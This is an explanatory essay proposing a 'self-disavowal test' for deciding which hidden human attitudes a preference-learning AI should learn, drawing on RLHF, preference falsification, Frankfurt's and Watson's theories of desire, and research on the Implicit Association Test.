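# Self-disavowal as a test for which hidden preferences an AI should learn

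## What is the self-disavowal test, and what is it meant to separate?

The self-disavowal test is a rule for AI systems that learn what people want. It uses a person's reason for hiding an attitude to decide whether the system should learn it. The system should learn an attitude that someone hides for fear of punishment, but not one that he hides because he rejects it himself. No published work appears to use the name. The rule combines ideas from the philosophy of desire, psychological research on prejudice, and value learning, the technical field that studies how machines can infer human goals.

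Howard and Judith are two invented people in a town where families from an immigrant minority have recently settled. When a neighbour or a pollster asks, both say the newcomers are as welcome as anyone. Yet both treat them coolly. They cut conversations short, choose another seat on the bus, and call a different plumber. Someone who knew only their answers and conduct would think they were the same sort of person. But Howard endorses his coolness. He thinks the families should not have come, and he keeps quiet because he runs a shop and would lose customers. Judith believes the answer she gives. She has noticed how she behaves, is dismayed by it, and would get rid of the reaction tomorrow if she could.

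A third resident, Pavel, hides a harmless preference. He would like the town to stop paying for its summer festival. His coworkers all love the festival, and he remembers how they treated the last person who complained, so every July he turns up and claps.

### How a system learns from preference data

Preference data are the choices, ratings, comparisons or behaviour from which an AI system infers what people want. The best-known way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust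 the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

The second step usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Nobody observes the scores directly, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that comparisons between pairs can only determine the differences between scores.

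Suppose Pavel compares two answers about the festival while his colleagues watch. He privately prefers the critical answer by one point, but he expects trouble if they see him choose it, and that counts two points against it. His choices follow the sum, minus one, so he picks the critical answer about 27% of the time, compared with 73% in private. A reward model fitted to his choices will settle on minus one, as it would for someone who really did prefer the flattering answer by one point. The same arithmetic applies to Judith, except that her extra term is a reaction she disowns, and it enters through her conduct. More data of the same kind will make the estimate of the sum more precise but will not separate it into its parts.

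It is hard to know how much fear there is in ordinary rating work, where a paid annotator answers to an employer rather than to neighbours. But raters are only one source of data about preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) write in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that online platforms infer what users like mainly from their behaviour, and have largely dropped systems that rely on users' own ratings because those predict behaviour less well. Chatbot developers use both ratings and behaviour. OpenAI says in *Expanding on sycophancy* that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, and that the company compares candidate models partly by usage patterns.

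A system that learns from what people say in public will miss Pavel's objection and credit Howard with warmth he does not feel. One that learns from people's conduct will pick up Judith's coolness and treat it as something she wants more of.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's evaluations but is not given to the reward model as input, such as which annotator gave which answer. A person's reason for hiding an attitude is hidden context in this sense. The paper also notes that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to pull the learned reward their way, which is a different motive from fear of other people.

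Work on the quality of preference data has so far mostly looked for a different problem. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort annotators' responses into four types: answers with no opinion behind them, preferences made up on the spot, measurement errors, and genuine preferences. They do not claim that the list is complete, and it has no category for a genuine preference that someone misstates out of fear, or for a reaction that the person who has it disowns. In a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but they say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

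Ghafouri and colleagues mainly test for consistency, checking whether the annotator gives the same answer on another day or when the wording or order changes. Howard would pass easily, since he has customers to lose and gives the polite answer every time. Another mark of a genuine preference, for them, is that it predicts what the person actually chooses. Howard's polite answer fails that test, but so does Judith's, even though hers is the answer she stands by.

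### Hiding from other people

The economist Timur Kuran's standard term for what Howard does is *preference falsification*, which means misstating what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In a passage from his book quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran distinguishes the preference a person conveys to others from the private preference, "what he would express in the absence of social pressures". In the Hidden Brain podcast episode *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), he adds that preference falsification goes further than self-censorship, because a person may argue for the side he privately opposes. In one of his examples, members of a university department under pressure to hire more women worried privately that deciding in advance to hire a woman would lower quality, but none of them said so when everyone was together.

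Kuran's examples from Eastern Europe show that fear can distort behaviour as well as speech. After the dissident Václav Havel signed a declaration on human rights in communist Czechoslovakia, friends who admired him crossed the street to avoid greeting him. Someone who despised Havel would have done the same, so a system that inferred people's real views from their conduct instead of their statements would have got these friends wrong. Removing a regime does not solve this problem either. After 1989, Kuran recalls, a reporter sent to Prague could not find a single communist, because the old loyalists now had something to fear, and it had become difficult to tell sincere believers from former pretenders.

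The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described the *spiral of silence* in two 1974 articles. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, she wanted to explain why expectations about who would win the 1965 West German election swung sharply while the two main parties ran level in voting intentions. She proposed that people watch the climate of opinion and fall silent if they think they are outnumbered. Their silence makes the other side look larger than it is, so more of them fall silent. *Spiral of Silence* gives the example of a workplace initiative that appears to have unanimous support because each doubter takes the others' silence for agreement.

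Falsifying a preference gives a learning system wrong data, while staying silent leaves a gap that the system has to fill. Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which, as Franklin and colleagues explain, assumes that a user's preferences resemble those of other users with similar behaviour or background. Such a system would attribute to Pavel the enthusiasm of the colleagues he is afraid of.

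### Hiding from oneself, or disowning

Judith's case comes from a separate literature on *implicit bias*, a tendency to respond, often automatically, to members of a social group in ways that need not match one's avowed views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but distrusts feedback from female colleagues or hires a man over an equally qualified woman. Psychologists at first described such biases as unconscious. Recent findings have challenged that, and Judith is not unusual in being well aware of hers. If Frank has never noticed his bias, whether he disowns it depends on what he would think once he found out.

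A reaction can be automatic without being disowned, however. Howard's coolness on the bus may be just as quick and unplanned as Judith's. But Judith also has a *second-order desire*, a desire about her own desires, which Howard lacks. She wishes not to be moved by her dislike. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose theory explains why such wishes might carry authority. Howard wants nobody to find out about his coolness, but that is a wish about what other people know, and he could have it while being content with the coolness itself.

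### The rule stated

A hidden attitude is any evaluation of something or someone that a person does not express openly. A sanction is any penalty that other people may impose for it, from disapproval to loss of work or legal punishment. The test then has two halves:

- If a person hides an attitude because she fears a sanction, the system should recover it and count it as part of what she wants.
- If a person hides an attitude because she herself rejects it on reflection, the system should leave it out of what she wants, even if it influences her conduct.

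Self-disavowal is the name for that rejection, and its opposite, standing by an attitude after considering it, is reflective endorsement.

A system can leave an attitude out of its goals and still use information about it. It should not treat Judith's tendency to avoid certain people as a goal to serve, but it may well need to track that tendency, if only to discount it when working out whom she would like to meet.

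Much depends on the word "because", since people often have both motives. Judith would surely be embarrassed if the neighbours noticed how she behaves. The sensible reading is that the first half applies to attitudes the holder would keep if the fear went away. If they were promised complete anonymity, Howard and Judith might both admit to the coolness, Howard as an opinion and Judith as a fault. A method that only gets people to admit what they feel therefore doesn't show whether they endorse it. Psychologists have separate scales for avoiding prejudice because of one's own standards and avoiding it out of concern for how others will react, so it may be possible to measure the two motives.

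The rule makes no reference to whether the attitude is good. This is easiest to see by comparing the rule with the simpler ones a designer might use instead.

| Rule for the system | Howard | Judith | Pavel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what people say in public | Welcomes the newcomers | Welcomes the newcomers | Supports the festival |
| Learn from how they act | Cool towards them | Cool towards them | Supports the festival |
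| Recover every hidden attitude | Cool towards them | Cool towards them | Opposes the festival |
| Recover hidden attitudes, then screen out prejudice | Coolness removed | Coolness removed | Opposes the festival |
| Self-disavowal test | Cool towards them | Welcomes the newcomers | Opposes the festival |

Only the last rule treats Howard and Judith differently. It differs from full recovery only over Judith, and from the screening rule over Howard, whose prejudice the AI would learn because he endorses it. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hoped the test would keep prejudice out of AI systems. Because the test ignores what a preference is about, it can also exclude good ones. If a soldier is ashamed of the pity he feels for prisoners and wants to be rid of it, the test would leave his pity out.

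Franklin and colleagues, writing about how AI systems change people's preferences, probably come closest in writing about AI to stating the idea explicitly. They define preference broadly enough to include automatic and unconscious likings, and they observe that people also have preferences about their preferences, which they call meta-preferences. They write that people can "harbor sexist or racist instincts which they desire not to have". Judith is in this situation, and under their definition her coolness is a preference that she holds but does not endorse.

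Franklin and colleagues also give the other half of the test in outline when they mention idealised preferences, which many fields appeal to. These are the preferences a person would have with rational reflection, full information, enough time and no pressure. Without pressure, Pavel's view of the festival would come out, and on reflection Judith disavows her reaction. But they do not turn this into a rule about which hidden attitudes a system should learn, and they are wary of treating the reflective self as the final authority, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

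They add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. The test as stated above leaves out this qualification. That makes no difference for Judith, whose dismay is strong. But if someone works seventy hours a week for money and faintly wishes he cared less about it, an AI applying the test literally would disregard his main ambition.

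## Why would a person's own rejection disqualify an attitude?

Judith feels cool towards her new neighbours and wishes she didn't. Both attitudes are hers, and on the bus the coolness prevails. Under the self-disavowal test, an AI should side with the wish. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and David Lewis offer philosophical theories that could justify this, but the theories differ on people whose minds are less settled than Judith's.

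### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or change seats on a bus. A second-order desire, like Judith's wish, is about a first-order one. Many first-order desires never lead to action, and Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the one that, in Sider's words, "succeeds in producing action" (*Frankfurt's Compatibilism*).

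A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will, which is more than just wanting to have that first-order desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, retells Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about addiction. The man wants to feel a craving for heroin, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take any. He therefore has a second-order desire to crave heroin but no second-order volition.

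Volitions matter more for an AI because a system that adopts someone's attitude as a goal will act on that attitude. A surgeon may not mind feeling queasy as long as the queasiness never affects her work. But a scheduling assistant that learned to steer her away from bloody operations would let it affect her work, against her wishes.

Frankfurt then compares addicts who crave the same drug and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to prevail. He takes the drug anyway. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt writes that this addict may say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a wanton, an addict who may have the same conflicting first-order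 desires as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which of them prevails.

The wanton shows why a conflict of desires is not enough to make a craving alien. Anyone who wants both to eat cake and to lose weight has such a conflict. When the wanton takes the drug, one of his desires is defeated, but he does not lose anything himself because he did not care which desire won. The unwilling addict does lose, because he wanted his desire to abstain to win. A friend who brings him the drug therefore works against him, whereas a friend who brings it to the willing addict gives that addict what he wants.

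None of this depends on self-control. On Frankfurt's account, as the philosopher Scanlon explains it, the willing addict lacks free will because his craving would move him whether or not he approved of it, and it is just luck that he does. But he still acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), a systematic defence of Frankfurt's verdicts, argues that both addicts lack control but differ in whether their actions express who they are. The test works the same way. Howard may be no more able than Judith to warm to the newcomers, and Judith's coolness counts as disowned even if she could overcome it with some effort.

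### Values instead of higher desires

Watson agrees with Frankfurt that some of a person's wants are less her own than others, but he thinks Frankfurt misidentified what makes the difference. Watson distinguishes desiring from valuing. To value something is to judge it good or worth doing, and people can desire things they do not value at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player, losing badly, who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any benefit in the act, not even one too small to justify it.

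Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations behind her judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. The two mostly overlap, since part of valuing something is wanting it. When they differ, she may not do what she most wants, in the sense of what she most values.

Another pair of his cases shows what counts as disowning a desire. One man gives up sex because he has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling. Another regards his sexual desires as the devil's work. The first thinks he has given up something good for something better, while the second thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Only the second man has disowned his desire (though his rejection may owe more to a harsh upbringing than to thought, which is a separate problem for the test). A woman who would love to live by the sea but stays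 inland to look after her father is like the first man, and an assistant that concluded she had no desire to live by the sea would have misunderstood her.

Watson also describes a milder mismatch, in which someone values what he desires but desires it more strongly than he thinks it merits. An example is the man who works seventy hours a week for money and faintly wishes he cared less about it. He disowns some of his ambition's strength, but not the ambition itself. A system serving him should give the ambition roughly the weight he thinks it merits, which may still be high. A test that could only keep or discard an attitude would give his ambition either too much weight or none.

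For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He needs this condition because a strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts. If Judith has just had a row with one of the newcomers, she may sincerely say that her coolness towards them is justified, and regret it by evening. Watson concedes that it will not be easy to distinguish valuing from desiring in behavioural terms, which is a problem for systems that learn from behaviour. But he still thinks conduct is relevant. If someone were never inclined to act on an alleged value in suitable circumstances, that would count against their really holding it. So Judith can't disown her coolness just by saying that she does, and an observer would be right to doubt her if she passed up every easy chance to be friendly.

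Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), defines valuing in terms of second-order desires. To value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his euphoric daze without valuing it, because he doesn't want to want it. Lewis argues that the things that are really values are those we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Someone who wants to want a hermit's life may change his mind once he has vividly imagined February alone in the hut. Similarly, Judith's rejection of her coolness would deserve more trust if it survived her imagining the actual dinners with the neighbours.

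All three theories exclude Judith's coolness from what she wants. They differ over Frank, the believer in equality, if he has never noticed that he distrusts feedback from female colleagues. Frankfurt's theory gives little guidance here, since Frank can hardly have a volition about a tendency he doesn't know he has. On Watson's theory, the distrust already lies outside Frank's values because it conflicts with what he thinks of his colleagues. On Lewis's theory, the answer depends on what Frank would want to want if he fully imagined both ways of working. Watson's and Lewis's theories therefore allow the test to cover biases that the person hasn't yet disowned, but the system then has to infer what the person thinks or would think.

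### The argument for the test

In this section, an attitude has authority for a person if acting on it on her behalf counts as doing what she wants, not just what something in her inclines her towards. The argument for leaving out disowned attitudes is then as follows.

1. An AI that serves a person should serve what has authority for that person.
2. An attitude does not have authority for a person just because it influences what she does.
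3. An attitude that a person rejects on reflection has no authority for her.
4. An attitude that has no authority for a person should have no weight in the goals an AI pursues for her.
5. So a disavowed attitude should not shape what the AI pursues.

The first premise would fail if an AI ought to follow some outside standard regardless of what the person herself stands by. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this view. It argues that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant instead of matching an individual's preferences, and that a good assistant might refuse to harm others. That could limit what an AI does for Howard. But it gives no support to Judith's coolness, because a limit that protects other people can't make a desire she rejects worth serving. The good assistant in the paper also respects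 the person's own values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. So the premise survives if it claims only that the goals an AI takes from a person should come from what has authority for her, whatever else constrains the AI.

Economists in the tradition of revealed preference would dispute the second premise, because they read what a person prefers from what she chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this idea into machine learning, where the most common model of imperfect human choice sets the probability of choosing an option $c$ by

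$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person can expect from option $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. The model allows only for random mistakes. Judith's mistakes are all in the same direction, so a system using the model would infer that she wants distance from her neighbours.

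Inferring an attitude's authority from how a person acts also treats the willing and the unwilling addict alike, because they take the same drug equally often. But their other choices may differ. The unwilling addict would pay for a cure that the willing addict would pay to avoid. Someone who accepts only choices as evidence can therefore look at the choices people make about their own desires, and the unwilling addict's choices of this kind count against the craving.

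The fourth premise needs a qualification from Watson. An unsatisfied desire can cause suffering or interfere with a person's other aims, which gives her a reason to get rid of it. She might do that by satisfying it, but tranquillisers or a cold shower would work as well. An AI helping the unwilling addict should therefore take the pain of withdrawal into account without treating the drug as one of his aims. If large gatherings with the newcomers make Judith tense, her assistant might suggest coffee with one family, but it has no reason to suggest that she stay at home.

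### Why should the higher desire win?

The third premise is that an attitude loses its authority when the person rejects it on reflection. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here. A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Judith's wish to be free of her coolness would be one more desire in the conflict. If it gets its authority from a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth-order desire behind it, and so on without end. If it needs no such backing, it is hard to see why her coolness needed any.

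Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971 and replied that when a person identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to declaring that the series of higher-order desires stops there. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

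In his first repair, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compares making up one's mind to checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Gurrola (2022), in *The importance of self-knowledge for free action*, explains that such a decision settles which desire to follow now and which should take precedence in similar cases later. The rejected desire may persist, but the person is wholehearted because she is no longer ambivalent about it.

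A later essay, *The Faintest Passion* (1992), appeals to satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no inclination to change how she stands towards it. Because satisfaction is the absence of that inclination and not a further desire, she needs no higher-order desire to approve of it, and this avoids the regress.

Peeters judges that both repairs stop the regress but do not give sufficient grounds for human personhood. The test does not need a theory of personhood, but it does need a reason to think that being settled gives an attitude authority, and satisfaction seems to provide only a weak one. A clerk who once resented cringing before his manager may have grown too tired to mind, and then he feels no more urge to change than someone who has thought the matter through and approves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related worry, that preferences can adapt to oppressive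 or addictive surroundings without becoming better informed or more rational.

Another objection, made in *It's Easy Being Free*, is that if freedom only requires a person's first-order and second-order volitions to agree, she could become free by changing the second-order ones, and nothing in the theory explains why she shouldn't. Judith could end her inner conflict by no longer minding her coolness. This matters in practice because others can influence which side changes. An AI that recommends what Judith reads might make her comfortable with her coolness, and then learn it as something she endorses.

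Watson's own theory gives the third premise better support. In his view, people usually start by asking what is worth doing, and only afterwards form wishes about their desires. Judith thinks the newcomers have done nothing to deserve a snub, so she wants to greet them and to be rid of her coolness. Her rejection outranks the coolness because she accepts reasons for the rejection and can find none in favour of the coolness. Those reasons concern her neighbours, so the explanation doesn't require a hierarchy of desires about desires.

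Watson argues that a person's values have authority because she can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others she keeps, and would have no standpoint left if she rejected them all. A system trying to act for Judith therefore has to start from her values, even if they aren't good ones or she didn't come by them well.

Pavel's case gives another reason to prefer Watson's version. Suppose he sincerely wishes he enjoyed the summer festival, because July would be easier. He then has a second-order desire to lose his dislike of it. If the test counted every such desire as self-disavowal, it would exclude the preference it is meant to recover. On Watson's account, Pavel hasn't disowned his dislike, because he still thinks the festival wastes the town's money. He wishes he felt otherwise only because of how his coworkers would treat him.

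A desire to be rid of an attitude is therefore evidence of disavowal, but weak evidence when the attitude is burdensome. The third premise should be that an attitude loses its authority when a person rejects it because it conflicts with what she values. Feeling guilty is not the same as rejecting an attitude for this reason. Watson mentions people who were raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, and who may still feel an aversion to it when they no longer see any justification for staying married. Their aversion has lost its authority, and a system that took their guilt as evidence of their values would wrongly treat the aversion as one they endorse.

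### People who are divided, and people with no view

Gurrola notes that one person can have several higher-order volitions at once. Someone might want to be guided both by her desire for efficiency and by her desire to sort patiently through the evidence, when she has time for only one. A harder case is a farmer's son who feels a pull to take over the farm. Some days he wishes the feeling would go away, because he wants a life of his own, and other days he wishes it were stronger, because he thinks a loyal son would feel it more.

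Frankfurt's solution is for a person with conflicting desires to decide between them, which makes the rejected desire external to him. Gurrola contrasts this with the philosopher David Shoemaker's proposal that reflection can teach people which of their cares matter most to them, which makes the choice easier. Gurrola observes that one might doubt whether there is always a fact about what a person cares about most. Watson also allows for conflicts that cannot be resolved.

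The test gives no result until the farmer's son has settled the question, and an AI that supplied one would be deciding for him what kind of son to be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that in hard choices generally, a good assistant should help the person make an informed choice and remain agnostic about which option is best. Here, the assistant could tell him about farm finances and about jobs in the city without quietly slanting its advice towards either.

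People with no view of their own attitudes are much more common, if only because most desires are never examined. Hardly anyone has considered whether to endorse a liking for window seats. A system that learned only what people had explicitly endorsed would learn very little, so it has to count unexamined desires by default. Frank's distrust of his female colleagues shows why the default needs a limit. Gurrola's account of free action suggests one, since he treats a bias as a threat to freedom when the person does not endorse its influence or would not if asked. Combining this with Watson's view gives a workable extension of the test, which counts an unexamined desire unless it conflicts with something the person values. Even the extended test gives no answer for a true wanton, who has considered his desires and doesn't care which prevails, so it cannot protect him from a craving he doesn't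 object to.

### The same idea in AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is an early proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if, among other things, we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". That last condition has much the same effect as the self-disavowal test. Judith wishes she didn't have the coolness, so the AI would try to predict the wishes of a Judith without it.

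Coherent extrapolated volition is far more ambitious than the self-disavowal test. It pools the wishes of humanity, looks for those that cohere, and relies on predicting what people would think after changing a great deal. The test concerns one person and starts from the values she has now. It is therefore less likely to attribute to her conclusions she wouldn't recognise, but it will also preserve mistakes she would have corrected if she had known more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among theories that aim at what an agent or humanity would reflectively endorse, and they object that it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice.

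The paper's own account starts from the claim that people construct preferences out of values and reasons. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another and doesn't include the reasons for it. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers typically judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and that may not be the answer they would like to receive themselves. Their choices, in the paper's words, "merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn those standards of helpfulness and harmlessness.

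If preferences are only evidence of values, then a system that learns Judith's coolness as a goal has drawn the wrong inference. Where she sits on the bus is poor evidence of what she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several separate standards, weighs the results against one another as far as they can be compared, and then acts on the resulting ranking. Judith's standards would include fairness and kindness, but her coolness is not one of them. A system that worked backwards from her conduct would need to account for the coolness in some other way, or it would credit her with a standard she doesn't have, such as keeping away from newcomers.

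One remedy in the paper is to treat decisions that people make after longer deliberation as stronger evidence. That should help with Judith, who is likely to be warmer when she has thought over an invitation than when she chooses a seat. But it could do harm with Pavel, because his applause at the festival takes forethought and his dislike is more likely to slip out when he is off guard. Deliberation doesn't bring out what people endorse if they are using it to work out how to stay out of trouble.

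Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a subjective liking for that option, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Judith's coolness is certainly a disposition to choose, and perhaps also a liking or disliking, but it is not her judgement of what is better. On the argument above, only that judgement has the authority to set an AI's goals.

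## Is a disavowed implicit bias a preference at all?

Judith discovered her coolness when she caught herself changing seats on the bus. Other people have similar reactions without ever noticing them, and since the 1980s psychologists have tried to detect these reactions without asking about them. Under the self-disavowal test, an AI system should leave such a reaction out of what a person wants. But perhaps Judith's reaction was never a want. The test overrules it only if it is a want of some kind. If it is more like a slip of the tongue, the system only has to avoid mistaking it for a want.

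### How the Implicit Association Test works

Researchers use implicit measures to infer a person's attitude from their speed or errors in a task. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. Test-takers press a left or right key to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows trials from a version of the Implicit Association Test about gender and careers, which would suit Frank, who believes in equality but distrusts feedback from his female colleagues. In one trial, the name "Michelle" appears in the middle of the screen, with "Female or Family" at the top left and "Male or Career" at the top right, so Frank should press the left key. In another block of trials, "Male or Family" is on the left and "Female or Career" is on the right, so he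 should press the right key for "Michelle". Other trials show words such as "Business", which go on whichever side has "Career" in its label.

The score compares Frank's speed and errors in the two kinds of block. If he is like most people, he will be faster and make fewer mistakes when "Female" shares a key with "Family". The usual scoring adds time for errors and then computes

$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{inconsistent}} - \bar{t}_{\text{consistent}}}{s}$$

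where the two averages are his response times when the pairing goes against the stereotype and when it fits, and $s$ is the standard deviation of his times across both. If he averages 850 milliseconds against the stereotype and 700 with it, and $s$ is 300, he scores 0.5. A score of zero would mean that the pairing made no difference.

A standard IAT only compares two groups. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words may like White people more or dislike Black people, and the score will be the same either way.

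*Implicit social cognition* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2022) reports results from 1.3 million White Americans who took the race version of the IAT on a public website between 2004 and 2016. When asked directly, 58% said they had no preference between White and Black people. On the IAT, 73% favoured White people, and so did 69% of those who had reported no preference for their own group. The participants were volunteers, so these are not figures for the whole population. Judith and Howard would both say they had no preference, so the 69% could include people like either of them.

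### What one person's score is worth

A measure of a lasting attitude should give roughly the same reading a month later. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) analyzed six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people took the race IAT twice. It used statistical models to split each performance into parts, such as the automatic association and the ability to work out the correct answer. The parts related to accuracy were fairly stable between tests, but the associations, which the IAT is meant to measure, were not. Either the associations change with context or the IAT measures them noisily.

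Implicit bias scores also predict behaviour only modestly. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants, far more than earlier reviews. Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who founded the field, both worked on the analysis. Standard IAT scores had an average correlation of about 0.10 with behaviour towards social groups, so they accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in that behaviour. Results varied so much that a new study could be expected to find a correlation anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was 0.37 in the 13 samples with the most suitable methods and 0.02 in six with the least suitable. The typical study had only 40 participants, and Kurdi and colleagues say that many of the studies should never have been done.

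Defenders of the IAT can reply that questionnaires did no better. After allowing for measurement error, Kurdi and colleagues estimated that implicit measures separately contributed 0.14 and self-reports 0.11. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* later tested the IAT against 250 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.079, and the IAT reliably predicted about 60% of the outcomes.

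Other results in the 2018 analysis matter more for Judith. The IAT predicted spontaneous behaviour, such as choosing a seat, no better than deliberate behaviour, though many psychologists had expected it to do best with spontaneous behaviour. It also predicted behaviour better in studies where people's scores agreed more closely with their stated attitudes. The self-disavowal test is about people whose scores and stated attitudes diverge, so their scores may be the least informative.

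Researchers disagree about how far implicit and explicit attitudes diverge. Kurdi and Banaji report a correlation of 0.32 between the race IAT and self-reported attitudes on the public website. They also cite a study of over 24,000 people that found correlations of 0.69 for race and 0.91 for politics, using several measures of each kind of attitude and correcting for measurement error. They conclude that implicit and explicit attitudes are related but separate. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues instead that much of the variation in IAT scores is measurement error, and that after correcting for it, race IAT scores and self-reports agree so closely that there is no evidence of a hidden attitude people could be wrong about.

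If Schimmack is right, the IAT is mostly a noisy measure of what people would say on a questionnaire, and it gives no reason to think that people like Judith are common. It doesn't follow that there are none, since Judith noticed her coolness in her own conduct without ever taking a test.

The philosopher Edouard Machery is the most prominent critic of implicit measures outside psychology. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he criticises their validity, reliability and power to predict behaviour, and the lack of evidence that the attitudes behind them cause anything. In a guest post for Daily Nous, *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*, he complains that the field still hasn't dealt with the main problems after nearly 25 years. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, reply that these findings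 are anomalies only on particular accounts that researchers have long contested. In their view, implicit measures capture passing states rather than lasting traits, so we shouldn't expect someone to get the same score a month later. Machery was not convinced, because the original aim was to measure hidden attitudes reliably.

Whichever side is right, Frank's score gives an AI system at most weak evidence of a preference. If Machery is right, the score is too poor a measurement to show that Frank has a hidden attitude. If the other side is right, it may show how he was responding that morning. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* concludes that the IAT is not useful for labelling individuals as implicitly sexist or racist, and a system that labelled its users that way would often be wrong.

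Greenwald and his colleagues argue that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society. The same could be true of preference data pooled from millions of people. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a slight bias that most people share does not, so an AI system could learn that bias even if it is barely detectable in any one person.

### Can people notice their own biases?

A person has to notice an attitude before she can disavow it. Greenwald and Banaji's original definition of implicit attitudes, from 1995, made noticing them sound unlikely. They described these attitudes as traces of past experience that people cannot identify, or identify wrongly, by introspection.

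Adam Hahn and colleagues challenged this in 2014 by asking people to predict their results on IATs about five social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and it made no difference whether the researchers had described the results as true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications that Hahn had run or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and her own scores was 0.56 after correction for error, and it was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than online (0.37). *Awareness of implicit attitudes* (Morris and Kurdi), also conducted online and with a fairly diverse group of adults, found a considerably smaller effect than Hahn's original studies.

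These correlations compare the five predictions and five scores of the same person. A high correlation means that she knows which groups she is more biased against, but she may still have little idea how biased she is against any of them. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, had people predict IAT scores for pairs of foods as well as social groups. Participants knew the pattern of their scores about equally well for foods and social groups. But they tended to call a score "mild" for a social group when they would have called the same score "moderate" or "strong" for a food. So if Judith says she is a little cool towards the newcomers, she is probably right that she is cool towards them, but a system shouldn't rely on her estimate of how cool.

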